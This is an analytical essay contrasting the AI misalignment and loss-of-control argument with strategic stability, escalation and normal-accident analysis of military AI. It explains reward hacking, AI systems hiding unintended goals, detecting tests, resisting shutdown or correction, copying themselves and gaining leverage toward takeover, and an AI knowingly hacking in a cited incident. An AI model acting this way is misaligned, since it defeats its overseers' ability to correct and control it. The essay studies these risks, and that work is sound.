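# Recasting AI loss of control as a problem of strategic stability and escalation

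## AI loss of control and strategic stability as two separate arguments

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend, fear loss of control mainly because of misalignment, in which a system pursues other goals. Security analysts, who study war, deterrence and nuclear weapons, usually treat AI catastrophe as a problem of accident, miscalculation and war between states. This escalation framing takes most of its concepts from the Cold War, above all strategic stability. The two groups often discuss the same AI systems and the same disasters, but their arguments rest on different premises, and a person can accept either argument while rejecting the other.

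In a hypothetical case, two states dispute a strait, and one of them patrols it with an uncrewed vessel run by AI software. One night, while out of radio contact, the vessel fires on the other state's coast guard ship, though nobody ordered it to.

When a malfunction, or something close to one, may start a war, a security analyst worries first about how the rival will interpret it. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre raised this problem in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If an autonomous system fires on a country's forces, that country has to judge whether the other government sent a signal or had an accident. A human captain can work with guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Horowitz and Scharre judged that the software of 2021 could not, and would follow its programming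 even where the rules had stopped making sense. Nor can a government recall an autonomous vessel while the communications link is down, so it may have to apologise while the vessel is still firing. They grant that human forces pose a similar problem. The armies at the Battle of New Orleans fought after the peace treaty that ended the War of 1812, because the news travelled too slowly.

An alignment researcher with the same log files wants to know what objective the system was pursuing. If a sensor failed, there is little more to learn. But training may have rewarded the software for keeping rival ships out of a zone, and the software may have learned that shooting at them works. It would then have competently pursued an objective its makers never meant to give it, without malfunctioning. The researcher would next need to find out whether they can correct that objective, or whether retraining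 would only teach the system to hold fire when somebody is checking. The worry would be much the same if the vessel had rammed a fishing boat from its own port, because it has little to do with the rival navy.

Even the phrase "loss of control" means different things in the two arguments. When CNAS warns that humans might lose control over managing escalation, it means that they might be unable to direct the course of a war because machines are fighting faster than people can respond. Each machine may still be doing what its owner programmed it to do.

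### The misalignment argument in four steps

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives a short version of the misalignment argument for readers in international relations. It draws on older work, including Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Joseph Carlsmith's paper on power-seeking AI.

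1. **Training yields goals that differ from those intended.** In reinforcement learning, a central method for training AI systems, developers reward behaviour they like, and the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Even a system that recognises what its designers meant may follow the objective they actually gave it. There is a subtler trouble too. Reward acts on what a system does, while why it does so stays largely unknown, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. They may come apart only when the system meets conditions that training did not cover.
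2. **Most goals are served by power and by avoiding shutdown.** Whatever a system is after, more resources will probably help, and it will get nowhere once somebody has switched it off. This requires neither malice nor consciousness. The harm arrives as a by-product, much as the builders of a dam, in Stephen Hawking's comparison, flood an anthill without hating ants.
3. **A capable system may hide the difference.** If its designers would remove its goals on discovering them, it does better by appearing to share theirs.
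4. **People lose the ability to correct it.** A system far cleverer than its operators could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage. Any chance to stop it would have to come earlier, before it became superintelligent, that is, vastly more capable than people.

The evidence is stronger for some steps of the argument than for others. For unintended goals, Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward. They cite two reports from August 2026 on a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, one by OpenAI and one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. On hiding, they note that frontier systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour. Testing therefore may not settle the matter,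 because a system that passes might be well behaved or might only have recognised the test. The final step is still a forecast, supported by analogies with small children trying to control an adult or gorillas trying to control humans. These analogies show why the outcome is plausible, but not how likely it is.

Parts of the argument are also open to dispute. Some writers suggest that a superintelligence might adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on moral insights, and that a system could recognise such insights and still not act on them. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it did not justify great confidence either that AI systems seeking power for unintended goals are a grave threat to humanity's survival or that they are no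 threat. In an expert survey from the same year, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or higher.

None of the four steps involves a second state, and all of them could happen at one company in a world at peace. Rivalry between states increases the risk, because states in a hurry may skimp on safety work, but the argument does not depend on it. Rendall and colleagues remark that the reasons for expecting advanced AI to seek power and autonomy resemble those of neorealism, the theory that states pursue power because no authority above them guarantees their survival.

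### Strategic stability, second strikes and the security dilemma

The security analyst's argument starts from relations between armed rivals. Strategic stability is a condition in which no rival feels pressed to strike first, so war comes only by deliberate choice. Horowitz (2026) adopts a similar definition in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, but concedes that the idea is much clearer in the abstract than in any specific case. Even deeply hostile rivals can have a stable relationship. The United States and the Soviet Union remained enemies after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, yet within a year they agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders because neither wanted a misunderstanding to start a war.

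In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Geist and Lohn (2018) divide strategic stability into three parts that can conflict. First-strike stability holds when no state can launch a surprise attack without significant fear of devastating retaliation. Crisis stability concerns tense periods such as the Berlin and Cuba confrontations, when leaders are afraid to look weak and signal by moving nuclear forces. Arms-race stability holds when there is no inequality in military capabilities for any side to exploit. A threat of massive automatic retaliation is excellent for discouraging a surprise attack, but Geist and Lohn call it "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when somebody may misread a signal.

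Much of this depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A missile submarine hidden at sea is the standard example. More accurate weapons long ago made missiles in fixed silos vulnerable, so the United States, Russia and China also put warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, which an enemy has to find before it can destroy them. A government that trusts these forces to survive can wait when a warning is ambiguous, but one that doubts them may feel it has to use its weapons before it loses them.

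AI matters here because it might make hidden forces findable. Drones could watch for mobile launchers, and sensors could listen for submarines in narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Horowitz doubts that a disarming strike would follow so easily. An attacker who locates a launcher must still pass the location to a weapon, and by the time the weapon arrives the launcher has moved. The attacker would also have to do this for every launcher at once, across a large country that is trying to hide them. That seems a good reply to anyone who thinks the technology is nearly ready, but a weaker one to Geist and Lohn, who argue that a tracking system only has to be *perceived* as capable to be destabilising. The targeted state cannot inspect the algorithm, so it has to plan for the possibility that the system works.

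Here the security dilemma applies, because steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response. Geist and Lohn's example is Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone built to carry an enormous thermonuclear warhead to the American coast. Russian television revealed it in November 2015, when cameras lingered on a supposedly secret briefing slide. The drone needs some autonomy because communicating underwater is difficult. Russian leaders worried that American missile defences and precise targeting were eroding their ability to retaliate, and they probably wanted a last-resort second-strike weapon that could get around those defences on its own. Western observers who saw the slide, however, thought the drone was a doomsday machine.

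### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is a substantial increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. In the mid-2000s the US Air Force realised that it did not understand escalation very well. Morgan (2012), in *Dancing with the Bear*, recounts that a growing number of Pentagon war games had ended in uncontrolled escalation, even though the scenarios called only for limited intervention against clearly weaker opponents. Analysts first suspected overly aggressive players or the futuristic weapons in some of the games, but the games kept escalating with different participants and scenarios, so the Air Force turned to RAND for help.

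The resulting study was *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues. Its central observation is that the thresholds for escalation exist in the minds of the people involved, so one side may cross a threshold it cannot see. *Dangerous Thresholds* also objects to the familiar image of an escalation ladder, because "you cannot fall up a ladder". It instead compares escalation to a treacherous mountainside, where a party may climb down on purpose or slip.

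Deliberate escalation means crossing a line on purpose. The United States did this on the night of 9–10 March 1945, when it firebombed Tokyo and began a campaign of devastating area attacks on Japanese cities.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately does something that crosses a line the other side cares about, without meaning to cross it. Late in NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defence target because they suited the job. It was the first use of cruise missiles in that conflict, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw it as a major escalation. The strike happened exactly as the planners had ordered, but they had misjudged what it would mean to the other side.

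Accidental escalation comes from an event nobody ordered, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised act. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) recounts a near miss from 1962, drawing on the work of the political scientist Scott Sagan. At the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, and the alert spread to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had begun, and an officer caught the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

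The patrol vessel in the strait could fall under any of these headings. The shot would be accidental if a sensor fault caused it. The escalation would be inadvertent if the vessel's navy had told it to fire warning shots at a boundary, without knowing that the rival regards such shots as an act of war. A government might also have ordered the attack and blamed the software afterwards. The rival has to respond without knowing which of these happened, and how the crisis began may soon stop mattering because, as HCSS's *Back to the Brink* observes, not losing becomes a goal in itself once a crisis has begun. The classification depends on what people ordered or intended, and has no heading for goals the software itself was pursuing.

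### How the escalation framing grew

Researchers have applied this framing to modern AI for about a decade. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) argued that autonomous weapons would feed an arms race and make crises more dangerous. Opposing swarms might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, and fighting could then spread too fast for people to intervene, a danger known as flash war. They wanted a preventive ban on these weapons.

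In 2018 Geist and Lohn applied the question to nuclear strategy, drawing on three workshops RAND held in 2017 with nuclear specialists and AI researchers. They looked ahead to 2040 and set superintelligence aside as having "only limited relevance", since it would save or destroy humanity regardless of the nuclear balance. That April, Lohn and Geist (2018) wrote for a wider public in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Their article, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, argued that AI was a long way from turning on its creators but could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon.

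Horowitz's article "When Speed Kills" followed in 2019. According to the abstract of his talk of the same name, GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he considers how two features of autonomous weapons, greater operational speed and less human control over battlefield choices, affect arms races and deterrence. In 2021 he and Scharre, writing for CNAS, added AI accidents and hurried testing to the list of dangers. They proposed confidence-building measures to prevent unintended war: information exchanges, notifications and rules of conduct.

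By spring 2026, a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review had covered the subject alongside cyberweapons and other new technologies. Trinkunas and Lin, who introduced it, describe the contributors as collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term. Horowitz, a contributor, makes a more conditional argument. He expects states that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. He considers only algorithms designed for a specific task, not artificial general intelligence, which could follow broad instructions and take on new problems.

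Rendall and colleagues object to that restriction, which they find across most of their discipline. They argue that an AI race carries two dangers familiar from earlier arms races, being overtaken by a rival and setting off a war, as well as a third, that people lose control of the AI. They call any analysis that ignores this third possibility "drastically incomplete".

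## How machine-learning failures became "AI accidents" in security analysis

Security analysts took much of their vocabulary for AI failures from machine-learning researchers, including the word "accident." In security analysis, an AI accident is unintended harm from an AI system's failure. Many cases are what the term suggests, a broken sensor or a software bug, but the machine-learning researchers also used it for systems that work properly but pursue the wrong objective.

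### Accidents in the machine-learning papers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used "accident" for any case where a designer has a task in mind and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. It sorted accidents by where the process goes wrong and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Sometimes designers specify the wrong objective. If they reward a cleaning robot for seeing no messes, it may switch off its camera or throw a sheet over the mess, which is called reward hacking. In other cases the objective is right but impractical to check often. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask the staff about every item. The learning can also go wrong even when the objective is right. A robot that has learned to clean factory floors may use the same harsh chemicals in an office. This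 is an example of distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in training.

Unlike the other problems, a wrong objective is not fixed by more training. Amodei and colleagues point out that it leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data, since a system rewarded for not seeing messes only gets better at not seeing them. They also warn against blaming careless designers. Designers can usually reward only what they can measure, and a measure tends to stop tracking what they care about once a system optimises it hard. A system with enough freedom of action might even tamper with the mechanism that computes its reward, or coerce any person who supplies it.

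That comes close to the misalignment argument. But Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided superintelligence because they thought it led to needlessly speculative discussion. Security analysts who later treated AI failure as an engineering problem therefore had a good precedent.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, made the distinction testable in small simulated worlds, each with two scoring rules. The agent sees a reward function, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers want. A failure is a robustness problem if the two functions match and a specification problem if they differ, because the agent can then earn full reward while performing badly. The paper's problems include safe interruptibility (whether people can switch the agent off without it resisting) and the absent supervisor (whether it behaves the same when nobody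 is watching). In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team added a third category, assurance, which concerns monitoring and controlling a system while it runs.

### Arnold and Toner's three kinds of accident

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explained these categories to policymakers in Washington in a series of briefs, "Key Concepts in AI Safety". In the overview brief, CSET described robustness as staying within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, assurance as being easy for human operators to analyse and understand, and specification as behaving in line with the designer's intentions. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) then used the three categories to sort twelve fictional disasters, most based on real incidents.

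**Robustness** fails when abnormal or unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. In a standard machine-learning example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and often remains confident in its mistakes. People can also cause such failures on purpose, as when researchers made computer-vision systems ignore stop signs by putting a few stickers on them. In Arnold and Toner's military scenario, insurgents steal the code of a US Air Force targeting aid and work out which painted patterns it misreads. They paint "non-enemy" patterns on their own vehicles and "enemy" patterns on school buses. Analysts order strikes in the heat of the moment, killing 140 schoolchildren.

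**Specification** fails when a system pursues a goal subtly different from the one its designer or operator intended. The usual laboratory example is an AI system in a boat-racing video game that learned to steer its boat in circles around a harbour, repeatedly setting it on fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Arnold and Toner's own examples are a power company, a navigation app and a chip factory, but none is military. Horowitz and Scharre's naval captain would have worked as a military example, since nobody knows how to write his guidance down in full for a machine.

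**Assurance** fails when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system in operation. The DeepMind researchers had asked whether an agent would let people interrupt it, while Arnold and Toner write mostly about the people overseeing the system. In one scenario, software starts sending ambulances from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because the software's odd decisions have turned out well before. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Arnold and Toner's military example comes from real US Navy ship collisions, which involved no machine learning and were partly blamed on poor interface design.

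Both of the fictional military disasters are failures of robustness. Twelve illustrations are too few to establish a pattern, and Arnold and Toner may not have intended one. Still, an officer who turned straight to the military scenarios would conclude that AI in weapons fails by mistaking one thing for another.

### The missile-defence scenario

In "Phantom missile launches", US Strategic Command runs a missile-defence system named Global Eye. Because a few seconds' delay can mean a miss, Global Eye is allowed to fire interceptors without human approval when it detects a launch with high certainty. Unusual atmospheric conditions over the Bering Strait produce a glare on the horizon, which the software classifies as a series of missile launches, and it fires. Chinese early-warning radar picks up the interceptors as they reach the stratosphere, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under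 attack, order a retaliatory strike.

Arnold and Toner classify this scenario as a robustness failure caused by distributional shift. That explains why the interceptors launched, but not why China retaliated. The Chinese radar correctly detected American missiles, but the commanders misjudged their purpose. A better image classifier would have prevented this war, and a telephone call might have too. In escalation terms, the launch was accidental, while the strike that followed was a deliberate act based on a false belief.

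Arnold and Toner do not explain why the commanders would strike before anything had landed on Chinese soil instead of waiting and relying on their second-strike forces, which weakens the scenario. They based the story partly on the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when the officer on duty correctly judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be wrong, and on the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. People made the decisive judgement in both cases, whereas in the scenario nobody can make it before Global Eye's interceptors launch.

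Their remedies are four policies for the US government:

- It should collect reports of AI accidents and near misses, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aviation.
- It should pay for safety research, which received almost none of the billions that government and industry were spending on AI research and development.
- It should develop standards and build a national testbed, where agencies and companies could stress-test their systems.
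- It should work with other countries, possibly including China, which faces the same accident risks.

These recommendations are sensible for the glare case, since engineers who had read about an earlier near miss could add strange atmospheric conditions to the tests. They do very little for the case of the Chinese commanders, apart from the general suggestion of engagement with China. Horowitz and Scharre's confidence-building measures fit that case better because they address how one state interprets the other's machines.

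### Specification beside sensor errors

The same four policies are weaker against systems that optimise the wrong objective. Testers can check Global Eye against a glare because they know it should report no missile. In the harder chip-factory scenario, managers tell their new software to "minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line this quarter". The software destroys the plant's six lithography machines, each worth more than $100 million, by overheating them. With no chips to package, the packaging line never starts, so it cannot have an outage. This plan would have scored perfectly on a test that counted outages. To catch the problem, the testers would have had to think of everything else the company wanted, which the managers had failed to do when they set the goal.

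Arnold and Toner hope that testing will catch most such failures, but concede that even the most rigorous testing cannot anticipate them all. Five months later, in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) went further by distinguishing the ideal specification (what the designer wants) from the design specification (the proxy the designer writes down) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). Crude mismatches between these usually show up before deployment, as when a simulated robot exploits a bug to climb walls. Rudner and Toner worry more about subtle mismatches that emerge only over long periods or at large scale. Amazon, for example, built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people it had hired before. Its engineers discovered only after several months that it was marking down résumés containing words such as "women's".

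Rudner and Toner describe some promising research, including a method that has a system treat its stated objective only as evidence of what its designers want. This made systems more cautious and readier to seek correction. But they knew of no widely applicable test that could guarantee that a system's revealed specification matched its ideal specification. They concluded that, until research improved, machine learning would suit only narrow, tightly prescribed settings. This conclusion is much stricter than any in *AI Accidents*, and few governments or companies have followed it.

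Incident reports help only if engineers can correct the system once they learn of the harm. Amodei and colleagues had already doubted that this would always be easy. They wrote that a system that has found an easy way to earn reward will tend to keep using it. They suggested deliberately planting weaknesses as trip wires to expose cheating, but noted that a capable enough agent might recognize and avoid them.

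*AI Accidents* keeps only one sentence of this, in its discussion of assurance, where Arnold and Toner mention that an AI system might actively resist control, either by design or through a strategy it learned in training. In the scenario that follows, faulty wiring causes a passenger jet's autopilot to bank hard, and a stabilisation feature that engineers built on purpose dampens the pilots' attempts to correct it. Arnold and Toner give no example of learned resistance, the case an alignment researcher would care about most.

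The factors said to make accidents more likely also changed. Amodei and colleagues name reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and growing autonomy. Arnold and Toner name competitive pressure, systems too complex to follow (a point they take from the sociologist Charles Perrow), speed, untrained or distracted users, and many copies of one model. Arnold and Toner's factors mostly concern how people deploy AI, and none concerns what the system is optimising.

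CSET defined specification accurately, and Arnold and Toner asked for research money to solve it, but the choice of words probably mattered. In October 2021, *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) introduced machine-learning researchers to a similar list, with "alignment" as the heading for steering AI systems. Policymakers who read CSET learned about much the same problem under the name "specification", a word that could come from a procurement contract. CSET also grouped it with sensor errors and offered one set of remedies for both. Better perception and more data fix many sensor errors, but they can make a system with the wrong objective more effective at pursuing it.

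### CSET's mechanisms of harm

CSET's later work starts from recorded cases. For *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) studied more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection built largely from press reports, and then checked her categories against a random sample of 200. She classes harm as intentional when developers build a system to do damage, users misuse one, or attackers compromise one. Harm is unintentional when the AI fails, its human overseers fail, or a working system does damage because it does not suit the place where it is installed, which she calls integration harm. AI failures were the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 sampled incidents.

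Hoffmann's scheme improves on Arnold and Toner's in several ways. It would class the painted school buses as an attack on an AI system, probably combined with a failure of human oversight, where Arnold and Toner had only "robustness". It also covers weapons that hit their intended targets, under harm by design. Her cases show how badly oversight can fail. When a testing company used voice-recognition software to detect cheating on an English exam for British visas, the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings. Human reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas based on the results.

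Hoffmann, however, no longer treats specification as a category. Rudner and Toner had used recommendation algorithms as a leading example of a wrong objective. Hoffmann classes Amazon's search and recommendation algorithms, which promoted vaccine misinformation, as integration harm because they functioned as intended. She does the same with Starbucks scheduling software that optimized for the company's costs and left staff with unpredictable hours. Her remedy is an impact assessment before adoption, including consultation with the people affected. That might well have worked at Starbucks, where staff could have explained the problem, but it offers much less protection against an objective that a system learned in training and that nobody wrote down.

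The scheme also has no obvious place for a system that knowingly breaks rules. Hoffmann grants that intent is a matter of degree, but considers only the intent of developers, deployers, users and attackers. "Attacks on AI systems" covers people who hack an AI, not an AI that hacks someone else. That leaves "AI failures", meaning errors, malfunctions, degraded performance and biased output. The August 2026 hacking incident that Rendall and colleagues cite would presumably have to go there, though it fits poorly because breaking into a computer system takes considerable competence.

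In Hoffmann's defence, she set out to describe harms that had already happened, and journalists can rarely tell what evidence was available to a system. She notes that outsiders often cannot even identify the underlying model. But her focus on past harms also limits her finding that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. Many of the incidents involved simple single-purpose systems, so the finding is poor evidence about what highly capable agents will do.

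Six months before Hoffmann's report, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), had drawn the missing distinction between mistakes and misalignment. An AI agent that burns out a power line because it did not know the line needed maintenance has made a mistake, whereas a misaligned system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that works like instinct, so the definition does not depend on whether AI systems really have goals.

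Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their paper because, they argue, testing and other ordinary safety engineering can greatly reduce them. They propose to counter misalignment with better training and, in case that fails, with the precautions a company would take against an employee it does not trust, such as restricted access and constant monitoring. They also include a category for structural risks, which are harms that arise among several actors when no single one is at fault. By these definitions, Global Eye's launch is a mistake, the war that follows is closer to a structural risk, and the hacking incident is misalignment.

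Hoffmann's main proposal, mandatory incident reporting that gathers detailed information about the AI system involved, could help bring this distinction into security analysis. If the reports included the system's instructions and a log of its actions, investigators could at least tell whether an agent was never given a prohibition or was given one and found a way around it.

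## Normal-accident theory applied to military AI

Incident reports and tests help most when an accident has one cause that engineers can find and remove. Perrow, the sociologist on whom Arnold and Toner drew, studied accidents in which several small faults combine in a way nobody foresaw. He developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. He called these failures normal accidents because they are to be expected in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he allows that they may be quite rare, and by "normal" he means only that they are an inescapable part of the system.

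### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, so that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Perrow's argument depends on both. A university is complex, but a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. A dam has little slack, but its operators can generally tell what has gone wrong. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, operators may have to act at once on a problem they do not understand.

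Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, retells Three Mile Island to show how a normal accident happens. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. As the reactor overheated, control rods dropped in and stopped the chain reaction, but the core was still hot and the pressure kept rising. A relief valve opened to let off steam, as designed, but then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, facing some 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

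Perrow argued that extra warnings and safeguards can create new kinds of accident because they add complexity. The relief valve and emergency cooling system involved in the Three Mile Island accident were both safety devices, and at Chernobyl the test of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes two ways backups can do harm. Each backup is another part that can fail or interact with the rest, which makes the system harder to understand, and people who trust a backup may take more risks. Safeguards are still useful, and at Three Mile Island the control rods worked and nobody died.

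### Sagan and high-reliability theory

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear weapons. Warning sensors, bombers on airborne alert and command posts depended closely on one another, so a small fault could spread far, as the bear at Duluth showed in 1962. Sagan contrasted Perrow's view with high-reliability theory, whose supporters had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that had surprisingly few accidents. UNIDIR reprints his comparison, which is shortened below.

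| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal-accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Can good management prevent serious accidents? | Yes | Not in complex, tightly coupled systems |
| Where does safety rank? | First | Among several competing goals |
| What do backups do? | Make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | Obscure the system and encourage risk-taking |
| Who should decide when something goes wrong? | People on the spot | Complexity calls for people on the spot, tight coupling for central control |
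| Do organisations learn from accidents? | Yes, by trial and error and through simulations | Poorly, because people deny responsibility and reports are faulty |

The best evidence for the optimists in Scharre's report comes from American submarines. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 of them outside combat, about one every three years. After losing the USS Thresher in 1963, it introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict controls on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 the Navy had lost only one more submarine, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Scharre accepts that the programme worked but doubts that many armed forces in many countries could hold all their autonomous weapons to the same standard. He points out that Russian submarines have had far more accidents.

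Perrow's theory is hard to refute with any safety record. Scharre writes that normal accidents are inevitable over a long enough time and that nobody can reliably predict their rate, so decades without a disaster are compatible with the theory. High-reliability theorists could attribute the absence of accidental nuclear war to good organisation, while Sagan's readers could attribute it to luck. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary on an aviation case, makes the related complaint that complexity and coupling are standing conditions, and that only an event can cause an accident. The theory is more useful for identifying dangerous systems than for predicting when they will fail.

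### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. It can fire at them automatically or wait for its crew to approve each shot. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A second system, which lets friendly aircraft identify themselves electronically, should have corrected the mistake, but it failed. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

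The only remaining safeguard was the crew, whose approval the battery needed before it could fire. They had about a minute to decide and very little information besides the machine's classification, which they accepted, an instance of automation bias. The missile killed both men in the Tornado. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar without hurting anyone.

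After the Tornado was lost, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they would not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because radars placed closer together than usual had interfered with each other. The crew could not tell that the track was false, so the operator switched the battery from standby to ready to prepare for an attack. But the battery was in automatic mode, so switching it to ready amounted to an order to fire. The operator either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Investigators never established why it homed in on that plane, though its seeker may have picked up the nearest aircraft. The standby order was a sensible precaution, but it also made it possible for a crew to launch a missile while believing that they were only getting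 ready.

Scharre counts two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 11 Patriot engagements, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable. The rate was tiny relative to the number of opportunities for error. Sixty batteries were operating while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the advisory panel thought that possible encounters with friendly planes numbered in the millions. A weapon that is safe in 9,999 of every 10,000 encounters would still make 100 mistakes in a million.

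Scharre describes the loss of the Tornado as a simultaneous failure of three independent systems: target classification, electronic identification and the human operator. The third does not seem truly independent, because the crew got most of their information from the system that had already misclassified the plane.

### How much a shared cause matters

In an invented example, a country has two warning channels, perhaps a satellite and a radar, and each gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance that both give a false alarm on the same day is

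1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

or about once in 2,700 years. Now let 10 percent of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects both, such as a faulty software update. The chance of a joint false alarm is then about

10% × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,

or once in 27 years. The joint error has become a hundred times more likely although neither channel has got any worse. Adding a third channel would bring the figure down to one in a billion if all the errors were independent. If the same faulty update reached the third channel too, the figure would stay at about 1 in 10,000.

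The same reasoning applies to forces that share one AI model. Consider a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 uncrewed patrol vessels, each of which wrongly identifies a target on 1 day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, about one vessel errs on a typical day, and ten or more err together on roughly one day in nine million. If every error has a cause that affects the whole fleet, the fleet typically goes years without an error, and then all 1,000 vessels err on the same day. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so a test that measured only the average could not distinguish them. A navy might resolve one vessel's mistake with an apology, but 1,000 simultaneous mistakes would look like an attack.

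Real fleets would fall somewhere in between. Vessels with the same software still sail in different waters, and an unusual glare in one strait may not affect vessels in another. Scharre's worry is still a good one, because identical machines might all make the same mistake at the same time, which thousands of soldiers almost never do. He calls the possible result mass fratricide, with large numbers of weapons attacking their own side.

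How bad an accident gets also depends on how much harm a weapon can do before somebody corrects it, which Scharre calls its damage potential. He compares three weapons that could use the same software to find enemy radars. A homing missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that crashes into radars, can search on its own for more than two and a half hours, but it can hit only one target. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

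Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, suggests that regulators encourage variety in AI systems so that one fault does not spread through all of them. The arithmetic supports this, though different models trained on similar data could still share blind spots, and a military would have to test and maintain each model. The share of errors with a common cause also has to be estimated, and risk estimates can vary widely. At NASA, estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

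### Why machine learning may make normal accidents likelier

UNIDIR argues that machine learning increases both of Perrow's variables, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Even the people who run a trained neural network do not fully understand what it has learned, and in 2016 nobody could formally prove how one would behave. Many applications rely on a single opaque network, so little can stop a bad input from causing a bad decision. Maas adds that these systems act so fast that operators may notice an error only after the system has acted on it many times.

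His most interesting point is that near misses may be hard to recognise in an opaque AI system. High-reliability organisations improve by studying accidents that almost happened, but operators of such a system may get few warnings, and a good record may be a poor guide to the size of the eventual failure. If that is right, it weakens high-reliability theory where it is strongest.

Maas thinks some uses of AI are more prone to such accidents than others. When software advises a court on sentencing, people still carry out the decision slowly enough to catch some errors. In medicine and transport, everyone involved wants the system to work safely and has a reason to share lessons. Neither condition holds in combat, where speed is an advantage and secrecy is routine. UNIDIR notes that a commander may even prefer an unpredictable weapon because the enemy will find it harder to counter.

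Perrow thought that people must either live with the risks of some systems, redesign them or shut them down. Scharre chooses redesign for most weapons and would have a person approve each target wherever possible. UNIDIR is less confident in such human-machine teams, because the operator may not understand the machine well enough to correct it. It raises the option of a ban or moratorium, under which governments that want autonomous weapons would first have to show that the weapons are safe.

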